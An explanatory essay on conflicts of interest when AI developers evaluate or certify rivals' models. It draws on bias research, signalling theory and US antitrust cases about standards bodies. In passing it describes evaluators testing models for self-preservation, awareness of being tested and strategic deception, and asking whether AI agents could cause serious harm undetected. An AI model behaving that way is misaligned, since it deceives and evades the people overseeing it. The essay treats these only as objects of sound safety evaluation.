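# Conflicts of interest when a leading AI developer also certifies others' safety

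## What it means for an AI developer to certify others

Certification is a formal statement that a system meets a stated standard, and other people rely on it. Aircraft makers and shipowners need certificates before they can do much business, because passengers and insurers cannot inspect the aircraft and ships themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no certification system as well established as these. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models. Governments and customers want to know whether a given model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into computer networks it was not instructed to access. Few organisations can test for such dangers, and several of those that can also sell frontier models.

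A company that builds frontier AI and also helps certify other companies' systems is a developer-certifier. Its role in certification can range from running every test on a rival's model to only supplying the software that marks the answers. Combining development and certification creates a conflict of interest, which arises when someone who owes others an impartial judgement stands to gain or lose from the outcome.

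### Certification, evaluation and audit

An evaluation is a test or set of tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A tester might ask a model several hundred questions about laboratory technique and count the right answers, or let the model act in a simulated company network and see how far it gets. The results are evidence that somebody still has to interpret, because the same high score can be alarming or unremarkable depending on what the test measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, gives the example of a biology test that might capture dangerous capabilities or only general scientific knowledge.

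Certification goes beyond testing because a named body vouches that the system meets a standard, which includes a pass mark. Other people then act on the certificate without checking the test results, so a certifier's private interests matter more than an ordinary tester's.

An audit examines the company more than the model. The auditor checks whether an organisation has the controls it claims to have and whether they work. A company that chose weak controls could pass such an audit honestly and still release a dangerous model. The Frontier Model Forum also treats assessing models as separate from auditing, and its guidance on outside assessments excludes both auditing in the broader sense and checks of regulatory compliance.

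The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes the standard vocabulary for product assessment, classifies assessors by their relation to the product. In a first-party assessment, the maker examines its own product. Most testing under developers' safety frameworks, their published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk, is first-party. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a bank that tries out a model before buying it. A third party is independent of the maker and has no user's interest. ISO uses "certification" only for third-party statements.

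A competitor fits none of the three roles well. It did not make the model, and it is not a customer with a customer's reasons to be accurate. A bank loses the use of a good model if it wrongly rejects it and suffers the failures of a bad one if it wrongly accepts it, while a rival developer faces neither consequence. A competitor is literally a third party, since it is a separate company with no plans to use the product. But independence is meant to ensure that the assessor has no stake in the verdict, and a competitor may have a large stake, opposed to the maker's.

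### Four forms of the dual role

The most direct form is testing a rival's model. The developer gets access to the model, runs its own tests and reports what it finds, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's models in 2025. The result is an evaluation, but it would be closer to certification if a regulator, an insurer or a large customer based its own decision on the developer's report.

A developer can also help found and fund the body that sets the tests. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and three of them plan a further body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A founder can affect a competitor's chances without ever seeing its model, because someone has to choose which dangers to test for, where to set the pass mark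 and which models count as "frontier", and those choices can suit one company's way of working better than another's. Publishing advice is a milder form of the same influence. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI recommends ways to design outside tests and hopes to inform emerging standards. Those standards would cover OpenAI's own models, though its advice may well be good.

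A developer can also have a less visible role in certifying others by owning a stake in an evaluation company. The stake gives it a claim on the company's profits and perhaps a voice in who runs it, and the evaluator's staff know which models belong to their shareholder when they grade them. Evaluators can also depend on developers that own no shares in them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, points out that a third party that relies on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to keep its assessments favourable. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, depends on developers to some degree, though this is far from ownership. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and discloses that they have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies meter a model's use.

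Finally, a developer may supply the model grader, an AI model that scores the outputs of other models. Evaluators use graders because large tests produce more text than people can read. If an evaluator sends ten thousand harmful requests to a model, a grader can mark each reply as a refusal or as help. Even if the evaluator is wholly independent and the requests are well chosen, the results depend on how one developer's product scores the output of another's. The developer that made the grader may not know that its model is being used this way.

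### Where the law stands

No AI developer appears to have legal power to certify a rival's model. In the United States, the main public commitment is a voluntary accord that President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to put internal controls in place, work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether those controls work, and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports. These terms give no company authority over another, although Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

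*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three congressional proposals, none of them law in early December 2026 and one still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. Much would then depend on what counts as "independent", and on whether a testing firm partly owned or funded by a developer could qualify.

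MONITOR would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. So the government already does some official gatekeeping in practice, while a developer can still influence the verdict on a rival only informally, through published results, shared standards and common tools.

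### Who tests frontier models now

The US government's small testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's remit as serving as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing and collaborative research on commercial systems. This remit is to help testing happen, and it does not mention granting or refusing certificates. The centre also drafts guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a document about evaluating "uplift", roughly the extra ability a person gains from using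 a model.

The obvious public alternative to developers as judges in America, the US centre for AI safety, has troubles of its own. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings on particular systems. Two former officials told the reporter that the centre had also grown closer to the White House, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to an office there. Critics fear that the centre might now soften its findings in deference to the industry, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps money. In September, the administration had still not released the voluntary testing framework that it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI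 models remains hidden*.

Britain's AI Security Institute is better funded and tests models before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute an early snapshot of a model in September 2025. The testers looked for signs of misalignment, or behaviour the developer does not intend, such as attempts at self-preservation or awareness of being tested. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, examined a pre-release snapshot for strategic deception. Both could publish independently, but only after Anthropic had reviewed and possibly redacted the text.

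METR focuses on what models can do autonomously. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both in partnership with the developer. It also proposes that assessors analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether the developer's own AI agents could do serious harm undetected. Commercial auditors may soon join these groups. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

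### The case from expertise

The best argument for letting developers judge one another is the shortage of qualified outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, which is the developers' own body and has an interest in this conclusion, holds that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Thurnherr and colleagues have less at stake and worry a good deal about conflicts of interest, but they also accept that private companies hold much of the expertise and data needed to build evaluations.

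Testing whether a model would help a biology novice engineer a harmful pathogen can involve collecting questions from specialists and perhaps consulting classified data on existing engineered pathogens. The testers then have to find the prompts and supporting tools that bring out the model's full ability, and try to get round its safeguards. A weak attempt at any of this can make a dangerous model look safe. A developer that has built such a test for its own model has already learned from its early mistakes, and could run the test on a rival's model at a fraction of the original cost.

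Leading developers also have the money and computing power that evaluations require. The Frontier Model Forum notes that re-running a full set of evaluations takes substantial time and computation. Developers already own or rent data centres, whereas METR receives some of its tokens from the companies it studies. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that responsibly testing whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A frontier company dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

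Developers may also learn of a danger before anyone else does. Hashim and colleagues reported that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency called for an immediate upgrade of cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that discovers a danger first can check a rival's model for it before outside evaluators know to look for it. It may also have better tools, since an unreleased model that outperforms anything on the market can search a rival's system for flaws that a tester with only public models would miss.

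This argument is serious and probably right about skill, but it has a practical weakness. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators want to test models while they are still in training. At that stage, a developer would be less willing to let in a rival than almost any other organisation. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that access before release is especially sensitive because companies want to keep their intellectual property from competitors.

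Thurnherr and colleagues separate developing an evaluation from conducting it and from interpreting its results. Scarce expertise is a reason to want developers' help in building tests, and perhaps in running them, but it does not follow that developers should decide who passes. Thurnherr and colleagues concede that the boundaries blur, because interpreting a result accurately can require close knowledge of how the test was built. Most of the disagreement about developer-certifiers is over how far the verdict can be separated from that expertise.

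In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who writes about AI risk, imagined a scenario that divides the work between two hypothetical organisations. Magma is a leading company that could probably build world-changing AI within a year, and IAIA is an international agency that might be anything from a private non-profit to a treaty body. Magma makes its own systems safe and secure, strikes deals with other companies and produces things of general benefit. IAIA tracks AI projects, encourages good practice and acts to censure or shut down dangerous projects. Karnofsky wants a central, neutral body for work to which an AI company is less suited. Magma certifies nobody, even though the scenario assumes that both organisations are good actors. The closest it comes is choosing which other labs are cautious enough to receive sensitive information, and Karnofsky leaves open how Magma and IAIA would define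 "cautious". Separately, he warns that an actor deciding whether to release a risky system before someone else does may be naturally biased towards thinking the world better off if it acts first.

A real developer-certifier would have to judge companies with which it has different relationships. Some are competitors, including newcomers, whose customers it could win if they failed. Others are established companies whose cooperation it may need on shared standards and whose testers may soon examine its own models. A large rival can be both. Where the same standard applies to everyone, the developer-certifier also judges itself.

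## How a stake in the outcome changes a safety verdict

A stake in the outcome mostly affects close calls. Many systems give mixed test results, and two fair-minded certifiers could reach different verdicts on them. When a system stays harmless in every test, a developer that wants its rival to fail cannot easily reject the system without inventing results.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. An imperfect test gives each AI system a risk score. Scores for safe systems follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, and scores for unsafe systems follow one with mean 2. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. One system in five is unsafe. A false pass, which certifies an unsafe system, does the public 4 units of harm, and a false fail, which turns away a safe one, does 1 unit.

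If q is the probability that a system is unsafe given its score, passing the system has an expected loss of 4q and failing it has an expected loss of 1 − q. A neutral certifier fails the system when 4q is larger than 1 − q, which happens when q is above 0.2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, converts this threshold into a score. Before the test, the odds that a system is unsafe are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1/4. A score of s multiplies those odds by the height of the unsafe curve at s divided by the height of the safe curve at s, which equals e^(2s − 2). A q of 0.2 also means odds of 1/4, so the cut-off is the score at which e^(2s − 2) equals 1, which is s = 1.

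If the certifier still counts the public's losses in full but also gains 0.5 whenever it fails a rival, its expected loss from failing the rival drops to 1 − q − 0.5. It therefore fails the rival whenever q is above 0.1. This threshold corresponds to odds of 1/9, and solving ¼e^(2s − 2) = 1/9 gives a cut-off of about 0.59. If the certifier instead judges its own system and gains 0.5 by passing it, its expected loss from passing is 4q − 0.5. The critical q rises to 0.3, the odds to 3/7 and the cut-off to about 1.27.

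| Certifier | Fails scores above | Safe systems that fail | Unsafe systems that pass | Chance that a failed system is unsafe | Chance that a passed system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 57% | 4.5% |
| Gains 0.5 by failing a rival | 0.59 | 28% | 8% | 45% | 2.7% |
| Gains 0.5 by passing itself | 1.27 | 10% | 23% | 65% | 6.1% |

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 systems, 200 are unsafe. The neutral certifier rejects 168 of the unsafe systems and 127 of the safe ones, so 57% of its rejections are correct. The certifier that benefits when its rivals fail rejects 184 unsafe systems and 221 safe ones, so only 45% of its rejections are correct. Its bias is easy to mistake for caution because it catches 16 more unsafe systems, but it also rejects 94 more safe ones.

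In the example, the public's total loss from errors rises by only about 12% when the certifier gains from failing rivals, and by about 5% when it gains from passing itself, because the stake changes the verdict only in close calls. In the first case, however, the rival's risk of being wrongly refused rises by nearly three quarters. A verdict that goes against the certifier's interest is stronger evidence than the same verdict from a neutral body. This applies both when a certifier passes a system it wanted to fail and when a developer fails its own system.

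Larger stakes distort the verdict more. If a certifier gains g from failing a rival, the critical q is (1 − g)/5, so a certifier that gains 1 or more fails every rival whatever the test shows. A certifier that gives harm to the public only half its weight acts as if its stake were twice as large. Better tests reduce the distortion considerably. If unsafe systems scored 4 on average instead of 2, the same stake of 0.5 would raise the share of safe rivals that fail from 2.3% to only 3.6%. Tests of frontier models are often much less clear than that, as the Frontier Model Forum's biology example suggests.

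### What a biased expert can convey

A pass-or-fail verdict gives a regulator little detail about a rival's risk, so the regulator might prefer to ask the developer for its full estimate and then correct for the known bias. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows why this would only partly work. In its model, an informed sender whose aims differ slightly from the receiver's can convey only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

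In the standard case, the rival's true risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number and the regulator does not. The regulator wants to act on the true number, but the developer wants it to act as if the risk were higher by b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the regulator's action and the action that side wanted. The regulator cannot check what the developer tells it, and the developer faces no penalty for lying.

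The regulator cannot rely on exact reports under these conditions. If it believed every number, the developer would add b to each. If it subtracted b, the developer would add 2b, and so on. However, the regulator can rely on reports that give only a range. Suppose b is 0.1 and the developer reports only "low" for risks below 0.3 and "high" for risks above it. The regulator acts on the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer that sees a true risk of exactly 0.3 wants the regulator to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two reports. It prefers to report "low" when the risk is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so the regulator can believe the report.

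The same reasoning applies at every boundary, so each range is 4b longer than the one below it. With N ranges, these increments add up to 2N(N − 1)b and must leave room for the first range, so N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. At b = 0.05, the developer can send three distinguishable messages, since N = 3 gives 0.6 and N = 4 gives 1.2. At b = 0.1, it can send two. When b is 0.25 or more, it can send only one, so the regulator learns nothing.

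The ranges are widest at the end towards which the sender is pushing. With b = 0.05, the boundaries fall at about 0.13 and 0.47, so the regulator cannot tell from a hostile developer's warnings whether a rival's risk is 0.5 or 0.95. When a developer reports on itself and wants its risk to look lower, its reassurances are vague instead. The regulator in this theory knows the exact bias and is never fooled, but it still loses the detail. It would also lose detail from an honest developer that it wrongly suspected of bias. Crawford and Sobel also show, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

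All this depends on the regulator being unable to check what the tester reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an older one, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Silence then makes the receiver suspicious, so the sender often does best to show what it has. Safety testing comes closer to this older model when the regulator can re-run tests from their records or order a back-check (a second, independent test of a sample of cases). A tester's impression that a system "seemed evasive" is still cheap talk, because the regulator cannot check it.

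### Bias without intent

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer knows the truth and chooses what to report. Psychologists have found that a stake in the outcome often has an earlier effect, changing what people believe they have seen.

The best-known experiments use a lawsuit. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff put 98 business students in pairs and gave them all the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One student in each pair played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded. The judge had awarded $30,560. Students earned money or marks towards a grade for a close guess, so neither side had a reason to guess high or low. In the ordinary version of the experiment, plaintiffs still guessed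 $21,783 more than defendants on average.

The other half of the pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their average gap was $4,676, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample of this size, and 96% of them settled, compared with 65% of the pairs that did not make a list. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) report in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* that two other remedies, paying people for accuracy and having them write an essay for the other side, made no measurable difference. Explaining the bias to participants and testing them on the explanation did not work either. They came to expect the bias in their opponents but still thought they were immune to it.

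The timing of when people learned their role mattered more. Autor (2006), in the MIT lecture *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a version in which some people learned their role before they read the file and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. According to Bazerman and colleagues, learning the role late substantially reduced the bias, and almost all the pairs who learned late agreed quickly. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. This is a problem for developers who test rivals, because their testers usually know from the first day whose system they are testing.

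The original estimate of the effect was probably too large, however. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on the timing of roles in a computer laboratory. People who knew their role early again settled less often, but the difference was substantially smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favored there being no effect. The two researchers call their replication successful, which seems generous, since it supports the direction of the bias more than its size.

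Auditors are a closer match for certifiers than students who play litigants. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those supposedly hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those supposedly hired by the investor. No real fee or client was at risk. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that shut down after its client Enron collapsed.

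The result is statistically significant but not overwhelming, and a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, pointed the same way but was not significant. Still, the auditors shifted by eight percentage points in favor of an imaginary employer, which suggests that the worked example is not far-fetched. In that example, a stake of 0.5 raised a developer's overall pass rate for itself by six percentage points and lowered its pass rate for rivals by eleven.

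Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman ran a mock company sale with 112 people, half of them acting as agents for a buyer or a seller. Afterwards, each agent gave a private valuation and earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by about $130,000, although they were $4.2 million below the experts. Agents on a flat fee showed much the same bias as agents whose pay depended on the price. With only 56 agents spread over three pay schemes, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. Still, it suggests that a fixed salary is not enough to make a developer's safety staff neutral about a competitor.

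These agents were biased in favour of their own side. Babcock and colleagues cite an older study of bias against the other side, in which students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the infractions. Students from each university counted more infractions by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did. A developer that counts unsafe replies in a rival's transcripts is doing a similar task.

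Bias can also get into the evidence before anyone interprets it. Autor describes an experiment in which mock interrogators questioned suspects about a staged theft. Some interrogators had heard that 80% of suspects were guilty, and others that only 20% were. Outsiders who listened to the tapes judged 40% of the suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt, and 30% when the interrogator had expected innocence. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and these interrogators had an expectation, not a financial stake. But safety testers also question AI systems and choose how hard to press, so a neutral panel that later reads the transcripts may inherit the tester's bias.

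In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, a review of theory and earlier evidence, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way small concessions can add up over the years. In their account, an auditor approves a borderline practice in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly beyond what is allowed, and the auditor says nothing because an objection would cast doubt on the earlier approval. In the third year the auditor endorses a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it, and by the fourth the two are hiding it together. This is a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, and the review does not test it. But it fits a developer that certifies its own successive models, since a strict verdict on the new model may show that the last one should not have passed.

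The same review suggests that people give in to bias more readily when they only approve someone else's figures than when they produce their own. If so, a certifier could improve its judgement by writing down its own risk estimate before opening the developer's report. The later experiment with auditors does not support this, since whether they valued the item themselves before or after judging the company's accounting made no detectable difference.

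### Whether disclosure helps

People who cannot rid themselves of a bias can still disclose its source so that readers can allow for it. In the worked example, a reader who knows about the certifier's stake can treat a "fail" given to a rival as a 45% chance of danger instead of 57%. This corrects the reader's belief on average, but the reader still cannot tell which of the failed systems a neutral certifier would have passed.

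In practice, disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied advisers who helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins and who could earn more if the guess was high. People generally discounted the advice too little, even when they knew about the adviser's interest. Disclosure could also lead advisers to exaggerate more, partly because they felt morally licensed to do so once they had given a warning. They also had a strategic reason, familiar from Crawford and Sobel's theory, in which a sender who expects the receiver to subtract something adds more. The follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), examined the moral and strategic mechanisms in separate studies.

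In the worked example, suppose that a developer declares its stake of 0.5 and then, in good faith, starts to act as if the stake were 0.75. It now fails 41% of safe rivals instead of 28%, and a "fail" implies a 37% chance of danger. A reader who has corrected from 57% to 45% for the declared stake still overestimates the danger.

Later work has narrowed the finding but not overturned it. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments disagree, with some finding that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. They argue that the experiments with good results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Readers find it harder to correct for a sincere expert's slanted view than to discount a deliberate lie, and most people on a developer's safety team are presumably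 sincere.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars, but in a market where advisers had reputations to protect. They too found that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Disclosure adds more when readers don't already know about the conflict of interest. Everyone knows that OpenAI and Anthropic compete, so saying so in a joint test report adds nothing. Readers may not know that a developer owns shares in a testing firm or supplies the model that grades the answers. A customer who learns of such a tie may not know how much to discount the result, and the experiments suggest that most people would discount it too little. But a regulator who learns of the tie can forbid it, which doesn't require anyone to correct for bias.

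### When reputation restrains a certifier

Economists answer much of this concern by pointing to the certifier's reputation. A certificate has value only as long as people believe it, so a certifier caught slanting its verdicts makes its own certificates worthless. In the simplest model, the certifier gains g from one slanted verdict, people catch it with probability p, and its reputation is worth V. The certifier benefits from slanting only if g is larger than p times V. If its reputation is worth ten times the gain, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to keep it honest.

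This argument works where errors come to light, as they eventually do when a certified bridge falls down. A false fail is much harder to discover. If the developer of a failed system keeps it off the market, nobody finds out how it would have behaved, and p is close to zero unless someone tests the system again. A false pass can be exposed, but only if the danger causes visible harm and people trace it to the system. Reputation should therefore restrain leniency better than it restrains hostility to rivals.

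The bias would also be slow to detect statistically. In the worked example, a neutral certifier fails about 30% of all systems, and one that gains from failing rivals fails about 40%. An observer would need about 70 verdicts for that difference to reach two standard errors, and about 230 to detect the milder leniency of a developer that certifies itself. Comparable verdicts would be hard to gather in those numbers, because only a few companies build frontier models and their systems change with every release. The observer would also have to know what a neutral certifier would have decided about the same systems.

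The value of a certifier's good name also depends on what else it sells. A firm that only certifies loses its whole business when people stop believing it, whereas a developer that also certifies can still sell its models. But a scandal over rigged tests would probably damage trust in those models too, which might matter a good deal to business customers. Theory alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger. The value of a good name also depends on whose opinion the certifier needs, since clients who want an easy pass may reward a reputation for leniency, a common complaint about credit rating agencies.

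Worry about reputation alone can distort a verdict. An honest developer that finds a real danger in a competitor's system knows that failing it will look self-interested. If the developer cares enough about looking fair, it may pass a borderline system and put the public at risk.

The record of auditing is discouraging. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues find the research inconclusive on whether large audit firms resist pressure from clients better than small ones, as one argument holds. They also recount that, before Enron, Arthur Andersen's client Waste Management overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and US regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide accurate accounting data. Andersen risked and eventually lost a great deal, but one firm's history cannot show how many others behaved well for fear of the same fate.

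Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that losing a client is immediate and nearly certain, while disgrace is distant and may never come, and that people who face such a choice tend to gamble. They add that the firm as a whole may want accurate audits, but the career of the partner in charge depends on one account. Andersen had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations about Enron. The researchers would give such groups legal protection, because they think accountability works best when it comes quickly and from respected experts whose views people cannot easily guess.

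Deterrence is also weaker if the bias is unconscious, because people who think they are being fair see no offence to avoid. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, which Bazerman and Loewenstein wrote for the US Securities and Exchange Commission, dismissed better training and stronger sanctions and argued that only eliminating the conflicts of interest would work. That claim is stronger than the experiments support. In the lawsuit studies, which Loewenstein helped to run, people became much less partisan when they had to list the weaknesses in their own case, or when they read the evidence before learning which side they were on.

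## How a certifier can misjudge its competitors

A certifier can harm a competitor most directly by wrongly refusing to certify its system, and it is more likely to do so when it has a stake in the outcome, as in the worked example. The competitor then loses sales of that system, and perhaps of its other products.

A certifier can do similar damage through delay, without making any false statement. Suppose a model would have six months on the market before something better appears. If the certifier spends two extra months asking questions, the model's maker loses a third of its selling time, and the certifier can defend every question as caution.

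A certifier can also build a test around its own product, perhaps in good faith, because developers know most about the dangers they have met in their own models and the remedies they chose. If the certifier requires its own remedy, such as a particular kind of filter, it will fail a rival that achieves the same level of safety in a different way.

Finally, testing gives the certifier access to the rival's work. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, Ehsan (2026) points out that a tester learns where a rival's model fails. The tester can also collect the model's answers for distillation, training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. If the model is unreleased, the tester also learns roughly what its rival is about to sell. It can benefit from all this and still give a fair verdict, so checking its verdicts would not expose the harm.

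### The boiler letter

In a well-documented American case, a competitor misused a safety standard for boilers. Justice Harry Blackmun set out the facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982).

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a non-profit body that writes technical codes, largely through volunteers from industry and government. The codes are formally advisory, but 46 states had adopted its boiler code. That code required every heating boiler to have a low-water fuel cutoff, which stops the fuel before the boiler runs dry and possibly explodes. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for decades with a float that sank with the water. Hydrolevel, which entered in the mid-1960s, sold a fixed probe instead. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so its surface often dips below the probe for a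 moment. Hydrolevel added a short delay to prevent needless cutoffs.

In early 1971, Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought from M&M for several years, switched to Hydrolevel. An M&M vice president, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped draft the question to get a negative answer, and another M&M vice president sent it.

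An ASME employee routinely passed the letter to Hardin, who had helped write it. Hardin was allowed to answer it alone as long as he treated the answer as "unofficial". He wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The employee signed the reply without checking it, and ASME sent it on its own stationery on 29 April 1971. The appeals court later noticed a gap in Hardin's reasoning, because the fuel still stops in time if the installer mounts the device high enough.

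M&M's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code. Hydrolevel heard of the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not forbid time delays, but it "confirmed the intent" of the first letter and added a warning suggested by James, who by then chaired the subcommittee. Customers remained wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. James's part in the original question came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

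Six of the nine justices upheld ASME's liability. Five of them reasoned that an organisation must answer for people who appear to speak for it, even when those people are serving their own employers. Without such a rule, they argued, ASME would do best to supervise its volunteers as little as possible. Justice Lewis Powell dissented, arguing that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed a public-spirited body to ruinous damages. The trial court had set the damages at more than $7 million, which the appeals court found excessive. The companies behind the scheme had settled for $800,000 in total.

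Powell had a point about who paid, but the number of inquiries also helps explain how a dishonest answer could go unnoticed. M&M needed only an unofficial reply to a loaded question about a reasonable-sounding point of engineering, not a formal refusal. A rule against judging one's own employer's rivals would not have applied to Hardin, who worked for an insurer. International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) held a controlling interest in that insurer and bought M&M within the year.

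*Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), from the American Society of Civil Engineers, still defends industry volunteers, as long as committees balance the interested parties and everyone fully discloses their interests. The society is right that standards need people who know the products. But James presumably made no secret of working for M&M. He concealed how he had used his position, which a form listing his employer would not have revealed. In 1973 an M&M executive recommended keeping James on for his "skill in influencing the various code making bodies", and linked this strategy to a market share above 70%.

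In its own reform, ASME went further than disclosure and began publishing all written technical inquiries about its codes, along with its answers. In a few cases, the review before publication led it to correct an answer. A company in Hydrolevel's position could then at least read the answer when its competitor did.

### What US antitrust law asks of competitors who judge

The Supreme Court had considered a similar complaint in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association had denied its gas burner a seal of approval after tests that were not objective and were influenced by its competitors. Gas utilities belonged to the association and would not supply gas for unapproved burners. The Court let the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true.

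*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose after makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, tried to keep plastic conduit out of a widely adopted electrical code. They recruited some 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to approve plastic conduit lost by four votes. The steel makers argued that because governments routinely adopt the code, their campaign was in effect lobbying, which antitrust law protects. The Court rejected that defence. It accepted that private standards can help competition, but only if safeguards keep members with an economic interest from biasing the process.

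A certifier backed by a state government can have the same problem. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), practising dentists held most of the seats on a state licensing board that sent threatening letters to non-dentists who charged less to whiten teeth. The US Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by active competitors has no immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the market itself.

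US law therefore does not forbid competitors to set standards or judge one another's products. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. In 2004 Congress also limited the damages that worried Powell. A standards body that notifies the authorities of its work pays only actual damages, not triple damages, if it loses an antitrust suit. To qualify, it must work openly, balance the interests involved, provide due process and an appeal, and decide by consensus. Participating companies do not share this protection.

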